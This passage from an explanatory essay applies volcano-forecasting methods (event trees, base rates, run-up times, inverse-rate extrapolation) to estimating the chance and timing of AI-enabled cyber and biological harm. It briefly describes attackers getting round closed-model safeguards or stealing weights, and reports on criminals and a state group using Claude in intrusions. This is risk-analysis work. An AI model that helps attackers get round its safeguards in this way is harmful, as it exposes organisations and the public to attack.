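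"Real" in the top row means that the skill also works outside the test, and that contamination or another error does not explain the score. At the access step, attackers might get round the safeguards of a closed model, wait for an open-weight model with the same skill, or steal the weights. Any one route is enough, so their probabilities can't simply be multiplied together. If the three routes are independent and have chances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, the chance that all fail is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, which leaves about 0.5 for access. A tree with only the theft route would put access at 0.1 and understate the risk about fivefold.

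The steps are multiplied, so doubling any one of them doubles the result, but some have wider plausible ranges than others. The damage step matters most because its range changes the result by a factor of 15, compared with 4.5 for access, 3.5 for the attempt and 1.6 for whether the jump is real. This is awkward for AI developers, because their capability evaluations mostly address whether the jump is real. Even complete certainty that it was real would raise the result only from 1.6% to 2%. A test that showed the jump was an error would still be well worth running, because it would reduce this branch to zero.

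Much less is known about the damage step. Its probability depends on how well defended the targets are, how quickly their owners repair software and whether an attack spreads. In the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *A Mythos moment?*, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) conclude that the newest AI models strengthen both attack and defence, but that the costs may favour attackers. This is a reason to think the probability could rise, but it does not show by how much.

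The outer time limit also affects the numbers. With a limit of two years instead of six months, open-weight models would have longer to catch up, and the probability of access might rise to 0.95 and that of an attempt to 0.7, making the result about 5%. The invented chain in the previous section, also with a two-year limit, gave a 13% chance of serious harm. The two results differ only because they rest on different guesses, and a reader shown either one alone might easily mistake it for a finding.

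### Published risk models

Researchers have begun to replace the invented figures in such chains with better-grounded estimates. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains that researchers still depend heavily on expert judgement because many of the harms have no precedent, so they can't count past cases as volcanologists do.

The most detailed attempt is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI. It models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. It estimates the yearly loss from each kind with much the same formula as Anterola and colleagues use for expected harm, but it estimates the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker separately.

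SaferAI split the chance of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and first estimated every factor for a world in which AI gives no useful help. It then asked experts how the factors would change if attackers had an AI able to solve test problems up to a given difficulty. One scenario, ransomware against small businesses, required each expert to give 50 estimates, each with a range and a reason. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. After a first round, the nine discussed their differences and estimated again.

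For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues gave the questions to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different experts. With AI as capable as the best models of autumn 2025, estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The two decreases may reflect the method more than any real effect on crime, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the original estimates, and cutting off the high end of a range lowers its average.

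In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the two groups' estimates of how much AI raised total losses could differ by more than a factor of ten. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) nevertheless argues for simulated panels because they are cheap and fast, and because anyone can rerun them to find out which evidence an estimate depends on. Jackson and colleagues see a risk of circularity, because the systems making the estimates are the same kind as the ones being assessed.

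*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by another research organisation, GovAI, covers a narrower event, an attack by a program that spreads by itself and destroys data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. The main obstacle to building such a worm is finding an "elite exploit", a way into widely used software that gives the attacker extensive control without a user clicking on anything. In 2025, before Claude Mythos existed, GovAI surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with good records. The respondents' median probability of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that AI had made elite exploits widely available. Under the same assumption, expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

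Of these results, GovAI's comes closest to answering the whether-question, since it concerns a single large event and a fixed year. But the estimate assumes that AI provides the capability, so a full warning would need to multiply it by the chance that this happens in time. SaferAI's yearly losses answer the question less directly, because an expected loss of $100 million could mean a steady $100 million every year or a 1% chance of $10 billion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the probability that losses exceed a given amount. They also assume that attackers have full access to the AI, on the grounds that determined people can still get round most safeguards. In the illustrative tree, that assumption would set the access step to 1 and double the result to 3.2%.

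Work on biological attacks is less advanced. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) divides an attack into research, procurement, building and deployment, and aims to produce a score comparable to expected casualties per incident. Anterola and colleagues use a similar chain but estimate only the chance of success, not the number of attempts or the harm per success. In their chain, AI helps most with steps where the barrier is information. Steps that require physical work or practical skill limit the overall chance of success, though automated laboratories and AI design tools are lowering those barriers too.

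Some researchers use a different structure or a coarser output. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, in which several causes can feed into one node and defences can have their own nodes. As Jackson and colleagues point out, a standard Bayesian network can't contain a loop, so it can't represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses event trees to reason forward from a capability and fault trees to reason backward from a harm. Its assessors place the risk in bands, which is probably more honest when there isn't evidence for a precise figure.

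### Too many steps, and too few

A common complaint about event trees is that anyone can make a risk look small by adding steps. Splitting a step shouldn't change the result, because the probabilities of the parts should multiply back to the original, but people are reluctant to assign a probability as high as 0.99. If a forecaster adds five near-certain steps to the cyberattack tree and cautiously gives each one 0.9, the result falls by 41%, from 1.6% to 0.9%. Giving each step 0.99 would have reduced it by 5%.

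Newhall and Hoblitt were aware of this and advised using the fewest branches needed to get from present conditions to the outcome. Murray and colleagues similarly include a step only if failing at it would stop the attack, and they don't break down steps that nearly always succeed. These rules reduce the problem, but the person drawing the tree still has to apply them in good faith.

Leaving out whole branches is harder to guard against. After the second of their nine questions, Newhall and Hoblitt follow only eruptions driven by magma, because steam explosions without a fresh intrusion of magma are rarely large enough to be dangerous. That simplification was reasonable for most volcanoes, but it left out explosions like the one at Ontake in 2014. The cyberattack tree has a similar gap, since none of its steps allows for an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

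*Dark Speculation* (2025) treats unimagined catastrophes as the central weakness of AI risk analysis, because nobody can assign them a probability. It proposes that one group write detailed accounts of possible disasters and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. This should produce more branches, though there is no way to know when the list is complete. Jackson and colleagues report a suspicion, raised at their workshop of 22 experts, that many current models in effect give lower bounds on risk. Such a model can justify concern but can't by itself show that the risk is acceptable.

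### Steps that rise and fall together

Multiplying the probabilities is exact even when the steps depend on each other, provided that each probability is conditional on everything before it. Anterola and colleagues make this point about their own chain, and it answers critics' further objection that multiplication assumes independent steps. Problems arise when experts judge each step separately.

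Suppose a new AI system is equally likely to be very useful to attackers or nearly useless. An attack has four steps, and each succeeds with probability 0.9 if the system is useful and 0.1 if it isn't. An expert asked about any step on its own should say 0.5, and multiplying the four estimates gives 6%. The true chance of success is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.1⁴, or 33%. An expert who estimates each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded would say 0.5 for the first step but 0.82 for the second, because an attacker who has got that far probably has a useful system. The estimates for the last two steps would be 0.89 and 0.90, and the product of all four would be 33%.

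This is close to what happens with AI, since a system that is good at writing malicious software is likely to be good at hiding it too. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. Correcting it takes a lot of work, because a risk model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten parameters has 45.

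Murray and colleagues deal with part of the problem. They ask for each step's probability given success at the previous one and given the AI's test score, and their simulations draw all the factors from one expert at a time, so that an optimist's estimates stay together. This leaves the links among the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage unmodelled. In the online discussion of SaferAI's *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a commenter named Fabien argued that a profitable attack would attract many more attempts, while mounting losses would push defenders to spend more. SaferAI's researchers conceded that assuming independence was a limitation. They said they could model the links, but this would require even more expert estimates, and poor ones might do more harm than good.

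Fabien's larger objection to the whole approach was that experts who know about these effects could estimate the yearly damage directly, and would probably do better than a formula that leaves them out. SaferAI answered that specialists find narrow questions easier, that some older research favours breaking estimates down, and that a breakdown shows where the risk comes from. Fabien was unimpressed by the agreement that narrow questions produce, because if experts agree on every step and still disagree about the total, the formula is hiding their disagreement. That seems right, and a simple check would be to ask the same people to estimate both the steps and the total. A large gap between their total and the one calculated from their steps would mean that a branch is missing or that somebody has misjudged a step. SaferAI would like to do this, but has so far lacked the money and the experts'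 time.

### How exact the answer is

The last objection is that a figure such as 0.016 looks like a measurement. Newhall and Hoblitt met this worry among their colleagues at Mount St. Helens, where geologists were at first unwilling to give probabilities they could not defend statistically. Public safety officials and loggers said they often made decisions with equally uncertain information, and that any number from a geologist would be better than one they came up with themselves.

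When Newhall and Hoblitt deliberately pushed their estimates up or down, the final probability could change by more than a factor of ten, but it usually stayed within a factor of ten if they kept to assumptions they thought really likely. They considered this precise enough because most people's judgements about which risks to accept are no finer.

An AI tree may not do as well. Montaña's numbers are based partly on centuries of eruptions and a catalogue of real flows, whereas the damage step in the cyberattack tree has no comparable record. SaferAI's human and simulated experts could differ by more than a factor of ten on one fairly ordinary kind of attack. The illustrative tree gives 0.05% with all four steps at the bottom of their plausible ranges and 18% with all four at the top. Both extremes are unlikely, but even a moderate reading of those ranges supports nothing more precise than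 "probably between 0.5% and 5%".

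## Using base rates: how often warning signs end in the event

Montaña had an even chance of erupting because eight of its 16 past episodes of unrest ended in an eruption. This is a *base rate*, the share of comparable past episodes that ended in the event. It gives a forecaster a starting value for p before interpreting the latest gas readings or test scores. Few real volcanoes have as long a record as this invented one, so volcanologists pool records from many volcanoes. The resulting base rate depends heavily on what they count.

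### Counts of restless volcanoes

Phillipson and colleagues' study of 228 volcanoes, cited earlier, found that 78% of restless shield volcanoes erupted, compared with about half of restless stratovolcanoes and large calderas. Shield volcanoes are broad and gently sloping, like those of Hawaii. Their unrest may lead to eruption more often because a plentiful supply of magma keeps a hot path to the surface open.

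These shares leave out 94 volcanoes whose unrest had no recorded duration. The study also has the length of the quiet period between eruptions for 198 of the 228, and a count of those gives higher figures:

| Type | Erupted, among those with a recorded duration of unrest | Erupted, among those with a recorded quiet period |
|---|---|---|
| Stratovolcanoes | 44 of 93 (47%) | 91 of 133 (68%) |
| Large calderas | 7 of 16 (44%) | 12 of 19 (63%) |
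| Shield volcanoes | 7 of 9 (78%) | 11 of 13 (85%) |
| Complex volcanoes | 3 of 13 (23%) | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| Submarine volcanoes | 0 of 3 | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| All | 61 of 134 (46%) | 135 of 198 (68%) |

Most of the difference comes from 75 volcanoes that erupted and have a recorded quiet period but no recorded duration of unrest. Only five volcanoes that did not erupt have the same gap in their records. If the 75 erupted without any noticeable warning, they should be left out, because a forecaster would have had no unrest to start from. If they were restless but nobody noted the dates, the figures in the left-hand column are too low. The second explanation is likely for submarine volcanoes, since Phillipson and colleagues attribute the lack of reported unrest there to the difficulty of monitoring the seabed. For a restless stratovolcano, the study therefore supports a starting p between 0.47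 and 0.68.

*Global link between deformation and volcanic eruption quantified by satellite imagery* (Biggs, Ebmeier and colleagues, 2014) avoided some of these gaps by starting from volcanoes that satellites had covered systematically, whether or not anything happened there. It used 18 years of radar images, which can show the ground rising or sinking, for 198 volcanoes. The ground moved at 54 of them, and 25 of those (46%) also erupted. Of the 144 with no reported movement, nine (6%) erupted.

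Ground movement is a good warning sign. The ground moved at 74% of the volcanoes that erupted and at only 18% of those that did not, so movement multiplies the odds of an eruption by about four. This raises the probability of an eruption from 17%, the share of all 198 volcanoes that erupted, to 46%. The absence of movement is less reassuring than it looks, because it raises the probability of no eruption only from 83% to 94%.

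A forecaster who used 46% would still be overconfident, because that figure includes ground that moved during or after an eruption. When Biggs and colleagues excluded that movement, the figure fell to 31%. The figure is also lower over shorter periods. In a larger group of about 500 volcanoes, 28% of those with moving ground erupted over three years, including those where the ground moved during or after the eruption. The share ranged from 13% in rift zones, where the Earth's crust is pulling apart, to 33% at hotspots such as Hawaii. Biggs and colleagues expect the share to approach 100% over geological time.

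A later classification of more than 4,000 reports covers 427 volcanoes that were restless or erupted between 2000 and 2022. It confirms that more than half of unrest episodes do not lead directly to an eruption. But more than half of the recent large eruptions followed a separate bout of unrest or a minor eruption in the preceding years. A strict count would treat that earlier unrest as a false alarm, although it may have been an early stage of the large eruption.

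### Volcanoes or episodes

*Historical unrest at large calderas of the world* (Newhall and Dzurisin, 1988) surveys past caldera unrest in more than a thousand pages, and later volcanologists have cited it for two very different rates. Phillipson and colleagues cite it as finding that unrest led to eruption at 48% of calderas over 40 years. Others cite it as finding that only one or two in ten episodes of unrest at large silicic centres, where the magma is sticky and rich in silica, end in a magmatic eruption.

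Both figures can be right, because one counts calderas and the other counts episodes of unrest. If ten calderas each have four episodes in 40 years, and five of the calderas erupt once, then half of the calderas have erupted but only five of the 40 episodes, or 12.5%, ended in eruption. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the real figures, because the lower one also leaves out calderas with runnier magma, which erupt more readily. People living beside a caldera that has just become restless need the rate per episode, while the rate per caldera is more useful for deciding where to install instruments for the next 40 years.

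The rate per caldera also rises the longer the calderas are observed. Eos' *Forecasting Eruptions at Restless Calderas* describes a survey by Valerio Acocella and colleagues in which unrest eventually ended in eruption at 31 of 42 calderas (74%) between 1988 and 2014. A caldera counted as eruptive if it erupted even once in those 26 years.

Episodes are hard to count because it can be unclear where one stops and the next begins. Acocella's team found that 12% of their calderas were restless for the entire 26 years. *Unrest in Long Valley Caldera, California, 1978–2004* (Hill, 2006) describes four earthquakes of about magnitude 6 in May 1980, an 11-month swarm of small earthquakes under nearby Mammoth Mountain in 1989, and renewed swelling and earthquakes inside the caldera in the early 1990s. The middle of the caldera rose by nearly 80 centimetres in total, but there was no eruption. This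 unrest could count as one long episode or at least three shorter ones, and listing it as three would give Long Valley three times the weight in the base rate.

Finally, a count of how often unrest ends in eruption goes out of date. Phillipson and colleagues used Cotopaxi in Ecuador and Taal in the Philippines as examples of unrest that had not ended in eruption. Cotopaxi erupted in 2015 and Taal in 2020, so a forecaster who had not set a time limit beforehand could now count the earlier unrest as ending in eruption or not.

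### Unrest that nobody records

Phillipson and colleagues suspect that observers report volcanic unrest less consistently when nothing significant follows soon. A few months of tremors that die away may never reach a database, so the recorded share of episodes that end in eruption can be much too high. Suppose 30 of 100 episodes end in eruption, and observers record all 30 but only half of the other 70. The records will contain 30 eruptions in 65 episodes, a rate of 46% instead of 30%.

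Biggs and colleagues found this kind of selection in satellite research. In studies that tended to focus on individual events, 32% of the volcanoes erupted and 59% showed ground movement. In systematic surveys, which also reported when they found nothing, the figures were 12% and 17%. Researchers tend to pick a volcano because something is happening there, so anyone who treated the first group as a random sample would think eruptions were nearly three times as common as they are.

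Using older records adds cases but doesn't remove the bias. The US National Academies describe the historical record as short and biased, and most volcanoes have been monitored with instruments for only a few decades. Before that, people presumably recorded eruptions more reliably than faint tremors.

Better monitoring can lower the base rate. Scientists install more instruments at a volcano once it becomes restless, and then detect activity they would previously have missed. Phillipson and colleagues think that better telecommunications explain part of the rise in reported unrest over the 20 years before their study. If most of the newly noticed episodes are weak and fade without an eruption, the base rate will fall even though the volcanoes have not changed. The same could happen with AI as companies and governments run more capability evaluations.

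### What an AI base rate would count

Software flaws are among the few warning signs in AI security that people count in large numbers. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

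That is reassuring about any single flaw, but if 1.4% applies to both years, the number of exploited flaws has risen from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. A company that has to repair every dangerous flaw in its software cares about the number, not the share. Some of the flaws are also only weeks old, so attackers may yet exploit more of them. But owners can repair flaws that have been recorded, so part of the surge is good news.

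Public warnings about what a model can do are more like volcanic unrest. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, and withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) listed misleading news, impersonation and automated spam among the dangers. Nine months later, the company released the full model after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. In May 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* reported that five propaganda campaigns had used the company's models. Those models were much newer than GPT-2, and the campaigns did not seem to have gained much of an audience from them.

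Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) warned about AI in chemistry in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. They changed a drug-design model to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and within six hours it proposed 40,000, including a known nerve agent.

In January 2024, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from Britain's NCSC, judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation detected that September. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 targets and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the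 AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making the main decisions.

In March 2024, OpenAI held back Voice Engine, which could copy a voice from 15 seconds of speech, partly for fear of impersonation. The table adds these warnings to the more recent ones from earlier sections, with outcomes as of early December 2026:

| Warning | Signal | Feared event | Did it follow? | Time since the warning |
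|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 writes convincing text | Mass-produced deception | Yes, on a modest scale and with newer models | About 5 years |
| March 2022 | A drug-design model proposes nerve agents | Chemical weapons designed with AI | No publicly known case | More than 4 years so far |
| January 2024 | Attackers are starting to use AI | More and worse cyberattacks | AI-run intrusions, though their overall effect is unclear | 19 months |
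| March 2024 | Voice Engine copies voices | Impersonation | Yes, but it had already begun | Fake calls from "President Biden" came 2 months earlier |
| May and July 2025 | Two companies cannot rule out that their models help novices make biological weapons | A biological attack with AI's help | No publicly known case | 16 to 18 months so far |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview completes a simulated network | A surge in attacks through software flaws | Recorded flaws doubled, but the share exploited did not rise | About 8 months so far |
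| August 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is at its Critical cyber level | Astra meets that threshold | Yes | 25 days |

The compromise of Hugging Face fits none of these rows, because the warnings about cyberattacks were mainly about criminals and hostile states.

The base rate should include only warnings whose time limit has passed, not all seven. With an outer limit of two years, three qualify: GPT-2, the drug-design model and the NCSC's. Voice Engine is excluded because impersonation had already begun. One of the three came true, provided that the NCSC had AI-run intrusions in mind. Adding Astra would make it two of four, but counting early successes while leaving out open cases makes the rate too high. This is because a warning can come true within weeks but cannot fail until its limit has passed. With a limit of six years, only GPT-2 is old enough to judge, and it becomes a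 success.

The denominator is as hard to define here as at Long Valley. In 2025, two companies issued biology warnings about the same danger within two months. The table puts them in one row, but a list with one row per model would give biology twice the weight, and more with every new release.

These seven warnings are not a random sample, because they are ones that attracted attention. GPT-2 is probably famous partly because the alarm looked excessive at the time. Many jumps in test scores led to no warning and no harm, and nobody lists them. The record of harmful events is incomplete too, because companies often keep quiet about break-ins and spies try to hide theirs. With both warnings and events selectively recorded, it is hard to say whether the rate is too high or too low.

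### Whether the comparison with volcanoes holds

A record of past episodes is probably less useful for AI than for volcanoes, because AI changes every few months while volcanoes obey the same physics from one century to the next. But volcanologists count past cases largely because they cannot calculate the outcome of the present one. Diana Roman, a volcanologist at Carnegie Science, told Quanta Magazine that "We don't even fully understand the underlying physics" of eruptions. Magma, rock and underground pathways also differ from one volcano to the next.

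Past episodes can be misleading even at a single volcano. Campi Flegrei, a caldera near Naples, had three episodes of major uplift between 1950 and 1984, which raised its central district by about 3 metres without an eruption, so a simple count gives zero eruptions in three episodes. *Progressive approach to eruption at Campi Flegrei caldera in southern Italy* (Kilburn, De Natale and Carlino, 2017) argues that this count treats the episodes as independent when they are stages of one process. In the paper's model, the crust keeps about 80% of the stress applied to it, so each uplift starts from a more strained state than the last. The number of small earthquakes has grown with successive uplifts as the model predicts, and Rabaul followed a similar path before it erupted in 1994. If the paper is right, the lack of an eruption in the first three episodes is no reason to expect the next one to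 end the same way.

Warnings about AI and biology may be connected in a similar way, because developers build each new model on what they learned from earlier ones. Four years without a chemical or biological attack are some evidence about the risk from 2022 models, but much weaker evidence about the risk from far more capable ones.

A more serious difference from volcano warnings is that responding to an AI warning can prevent the event itself. Evacuating people doesn't stop an eruption, but a warning about a model can lead its developer to add safeguards and software owners to fix flaws. If no attack follows, the warning may have been wrong, or the response may have prevented the attack. The base rate of harm after AI warnings therefore reflects both the hazard and the response, so a low rate is not a reason to respond less.

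A forecaster can apply the same method to AI by defining an episode, fixing the event and the limit beforehand, and counting the failures along with the successes. But base rates from other fields do not carry over, so the 50% figure for stratovolcanoes does not justify starting from 50% for an AI hazard. The method also works better for some AI events than for others. Open-weight models have repeatedly caught up with closed ones, which gives a forecaster a series of comparable cases, and safeguards on the closed models do little to prevent this. There is no such series for large AI-assisted attacks.

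### When there are only a few cases

By the same calculation as for Montaña, one success in three warnings gives an average estimate of 40%, with a 90% range from about 10% to 75%. The 44 eruptions at 93 stratovolcanoes give a range from 39% to 56%. Both ranges account only for chance, not for doubt about whether the cases are comparable.

With so few cases, one judgement can halve the estimate. A reader who decides that the intrusions of 2025 were not what the NCSC meant would count no successes in three cases, and the estimate would fall from 40% to 20%. Reclassifying one stratovolcano would move the estimate for stratovolcanoes by about one percentage point. A run of failures is also weak evidence. Even if 45% of warnings came true, about one in 20 runs of five warnings would contain no successes.

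A base rate this uncertain should not count for much against good evidence about the case at hand. But even good evidence will leave a wide range of estimates, because forecasters who start far apart will still disagree after seeing it. Suppose a new test result is as informative as ground movement is at a volcano, and so multiplies the odds by four. A starting probability of 10% becomes 31%, 40% becomes 73%, and 75% becomes 92%.

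It helps to try more than one reference class. If counting cyber warnings gives a base rate of 60% and counting all AI warnings gives 20%, the forecaster should start with the whole range and say which cases account for the difference. It also helps to write "one of three within two years" instead of "33%", because readers can then see how few cases are behind the figure and recount if they disagree about one.

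## Estimating when, and how wide the estimate should be

A base rate gives a starting value for p but no estimate of F. To estimate F, a forecaster needs to know the *run-up time* (the time from the first clear signs to the event) and how much it varies between cases.

### How long volcanoes take

Besides counting eruptions, Phillipson and colleagues measured how many days of unrest came before them:

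| Type | Eruptions with a recorded duration of unrest | Median run-up |
|---|---|---|
| Complex volcanoes (several related vents) | 3 | 2 days |
| Stratovolcanoes | 44 | 35 days |
| Large calderas | 7 | About 2 months |
| Shield volcanoes | 7 | 137 days |

Only the stratovolcano figure is based on a reasonable number of cases. There were just three complex volcanoes, so one slow eruption could have changed their median greatly.

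A median also doesn't show the spread. Across all unrest, including unrest that came to nothing, the mean duration was 503 days and the standard deviation 1,295. Most unrest is short, and a few episodes last for years. A lognormal curve (one in which the logarithms of the durations follow a bell curve) fits this pattern better than a bell curve, which with that mean and standard deviation would give more than a third of the episodes a negative duration. The lognormal curve with the same mean and standard deviation has a median of six months, and four in five episodes last between one month and three years.

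If run-ups at stratovolcanoes vary in the same proportion around their median of 35 days, four in five last between about six days and seven months, with the top of the range nearly 40 times the bottom. This is a rough guess, since the spread comes partly from unrest that did not end in eruption. But it gives an idea of how wide a range should be when a forecaster knows only the type of volcano.

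Some volcanoes fall well outside it. Hekla, in Iceland, erupted in 2000 about an hour after its first signs of unrest, according to the National Academies' *Volcanic Eruptions and Their Repose, Unrest, Precursors, and Timing* (2017). Scientists knew the pattern from an earlier eruption and alerted the civil defence authorities within 20 minutes. Calbuco, in Chile, had only a few hours of weak earthquakes before a large eruption in 2015, and nobody forecast it.

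Phillipson and colleagues found little sign that a longer quiet period means a longer run-up to an eruption. Among 60 eruptions, the correlation between the two was 0.17, which would account for about 3% of the variation and could easily be chance. Redoubt, in Alaska, had been quiet for 18 years when it showed unrest in 2008, and it took about six months to erupt. Calbuco had been quiet for more than twice as long, but its run-up was shorter.

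Passarelli and Brodsky (2010), in *The Correlation Between Run-up and Repose Time of Volcanic Eruptions*, reached the opposite conclusion. They reasoned that the run-up depends on how fast magma rises, and so on how sticky it is. Their run-ups came mostly from earthquake records, while Phillipson and colleagues also counted gas, heat and changes in crater lakes, so the two studies did not measure quite the same thing. The correlation of 0.17 is also a weak test, because a few extremely long durations can hide a pattern in the rest. The question seems open, so people living near a long-quiet volcano shouldn't yet count on months of warning.

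### Extrapolating an acceleration

Run-ups at other volcanoes give a very wide F. Volcanologists can sometimes narrow it with signals from the volcano in front of them. The best-known way of doing this is the *failure forecast method*, which the geologist Barry Voight proposed in 1988. It starts from the observation that rock under a steady load often cracks faster and faster before it breaks. If r is the rate of some signal, such as earthquakes per day, then

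rate of change of r = K × r^α

where K and α are constants, with α usually between 1 and 2. When α is 2, the inverse of the rate, 1/r, falls by the same amount K every day. A graph of 1/r against time is then a straight line, and the forecaster extends it to zero. At that point r would be infinite, which is physically impossible, so forecasters read it as the time when the rock gives way and magma can break through. Voight and Cornelius (1991), in *Prospects for eruption prediction in near real-time*, call the graph an inverse-rate plot.

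Suppose that a volcano produces these earthquakes:

| Day | Earthquakes per day (r) | 1/r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.083 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.067 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.050 |

The inverse falls by about 0.017 every ten days, so it will reach zero on day 60. A forecaster on day 30 would say the eruption is 30 days away.

Real counts are noisy, though. When the average is 20 a day, chance alone will often produce 16 or 24. If the last count had been 16, the best straight line through the four points would reach zero on day 75, and if it had been 24, the line would reach zero on day 53. Errors in the early counts shift the date even more. Seven earthquakes on day 0 instead of ten would move it to day 44, and 13 would move it to day 86.

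The forecast improves as the eruption approaches. If the rate goes on to reach 30 on day 40 and 60 on day 50, chance might shift the last count by eight. This would move the forecast date by only about a day either way, but by then only ten days remain. *Probabilistic enhancement of the Failure Forecast Method using a stochastic differential equation* (2018) reports that the uncertainty also shrinks in real sequences as the data get closer to the event. Chastin and Main, in *Statistical analysis of daily seismic event rate as a precursor*, concluded that a straight-line fit to the inverse rate could give only a short-term forecast.

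The straight line is an assumption. If α is 1.5, the inverse rate follows a curve that flattens as it nears zero, and a line extended from its latest stretch reaches zero in about half the time remaining.

Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011), in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*, tested the method on 200 simulated sequences of accelerating strain that all ended in failure on day 1,000. During the last third of the period, the method predicted too early a failure date for every sequence. Bell and colleagues traced the error to taking the inverse. Ordinary regression assumes that errors are symmetric, but inverting a rate makes them lopsided. In the example above, a count of 7 instead of 10 raises the inverse by 0.043, while a count of 13 lowers it by only 0.023. This matters most at the start, when rates are low, and over many readings it tends to make the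 line too steep.

To fix this, they fit the curve to the rates themselves, using a statistical model that allows for the right kind of noise. This removed most of the bias on the simulated data. On the earthquakes before Etna's 1989 eruption, the new method came closer to the actual date than the old one. Both gave dates that were too early, and the old method routinely forecast an eruption for a day that had already passed.

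The Etna test was also done in hindsight, like most tests of the method. Voight and Cornelius showed how the method might have predicted two episodes of dome growth at Mount St. Helens and two explosions at Redoubt. A forecaster who knows that an eruption occurred can pick the stretch of data that accelerates most neatly towards it. Grasso and Zaliapin (2004), in *Predictability of volcano eruption*, complained that studies of eruption prediction often stop at one success at one volcano.

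A deeper limitation is that the method always gives a date for an acceleration, even if the magma is about to stall, because any falling line reaches zero somewhere. It estimates F and takes p to be 1. Extrapolations of AI trends, which the next section examines, often do the same.

### What silence does to the estimate

Once a forecaster has both p and F, every day without the event changes the answer. An event may not have happened by time t because it isn't coming before the outer time limit, which has probability 1 − p, or because it is coming but later, which has probability p(1 − F). The updated probability that it will still come is the second as a share of both:

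updated p = p(1 − F) / (1 − pF)

If 50 of 100 restless volcanoes will erupt, 25 will have done so by the time half of the run-up distribution has passed. Of the 75 that have not, 25 still will, so p has fallen from 0.5 to 0.33. When nine-tenths has passed, 45 have erupted and only five of the remaining 55 will, so p is 0.09. If p had started at 0.9, it would be 0.82 at the halfway point and 0.47 at the nine-tenths point.

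The same rule works for AI. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that an open-weight model will solve the Zero Energy network by the end of 2027, and a 70% chance that, if one does, it will be before July. If no such model has appeared by July, the 90% should become 73%. This drop follows from the original numbers, so the forecaster doesn't need to explain it as a change of mind. That is a good reason to publish F along with p.

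As time passes without an event, it can become less likely overall but more likely to happen soon. Imagine a 90% chance of an event that, if it happens, is equally likely in any month from July to December. At the start of July, the *monthly hazard*, which is the chance that the event happens in the next month given that it has not happened yet, is 15%. Suppose the event has not happened by the start of December. The chance that it will ever happen has fallen to 60%, but all of that chance now falls in December, so the monthly hazard has risen from 15% to 60%. People who hear only that the probability has fallen from 90% to 60% might relax when the monthly hazard is at its highest.

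The rule assumes that people would have noticed the event and that F was right to begin with. An eruption is hard to miss, but a company can keep a break-in secret for months, so a quiet period is weaker evidence against a break-in than the formula implies. Errors in F matter too. Two forecasters might both start with p at 0.5, but one expects half of any eruptions within 35 days and three-quarters within 70, while the other expects only 13% within 70 days. After 70 days without an eruption, the same rule lowers the first forecaster's probability to 20% and the second's only to 47%.

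### Never, or much later

We usually can't tell from the quiet period which of these two forecasters was right, because the chance of seeing no event by time t is 1 − pF(t), which depends only on the product of p and F(t). Suppose a hazard has a p of 0.5 and a 20% chance of arriving in the first year if it comes at all. The chance of a quiet first year is then 90%. It is also 90% for a hazard that is certain to arrive but has only a 10% chance of doing so in the first year, so a quiet year gives no reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

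More cases don't help if each has been watched only briefly. A forecaster who watched a thousand similar hazards for a year each, and saw about 10% end in the event, would have a precise estimate of the one-year rate but still not know whether the other 90% were harmless or slow. Only longer observation can separate them, as it did for Boag's cancer patients. Until then, the forecaster has to get F from another source, such as cases watched for longer or an understanding of the mechanism.

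Soufrière Hills, a volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, shows how long the wait for an eruption can be. It had not erupted since about 1630, but it had periods of unrest in the 1890s, the 1930s and the 1960s. Each time the unrest died away, and islanders came to regard the volcano as dormant. In 1995 it began an eruption that destroyed the capital. *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises* suggests treating the three earlier episodes as eruptions that might have happened. If each had a one-in-five chance of leading to an eruption, the chance of at least one eruption was 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Three episodes without an eruption were therefore about as likely as not, even though the volcano was quite dangerous all along.

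### Parkfield

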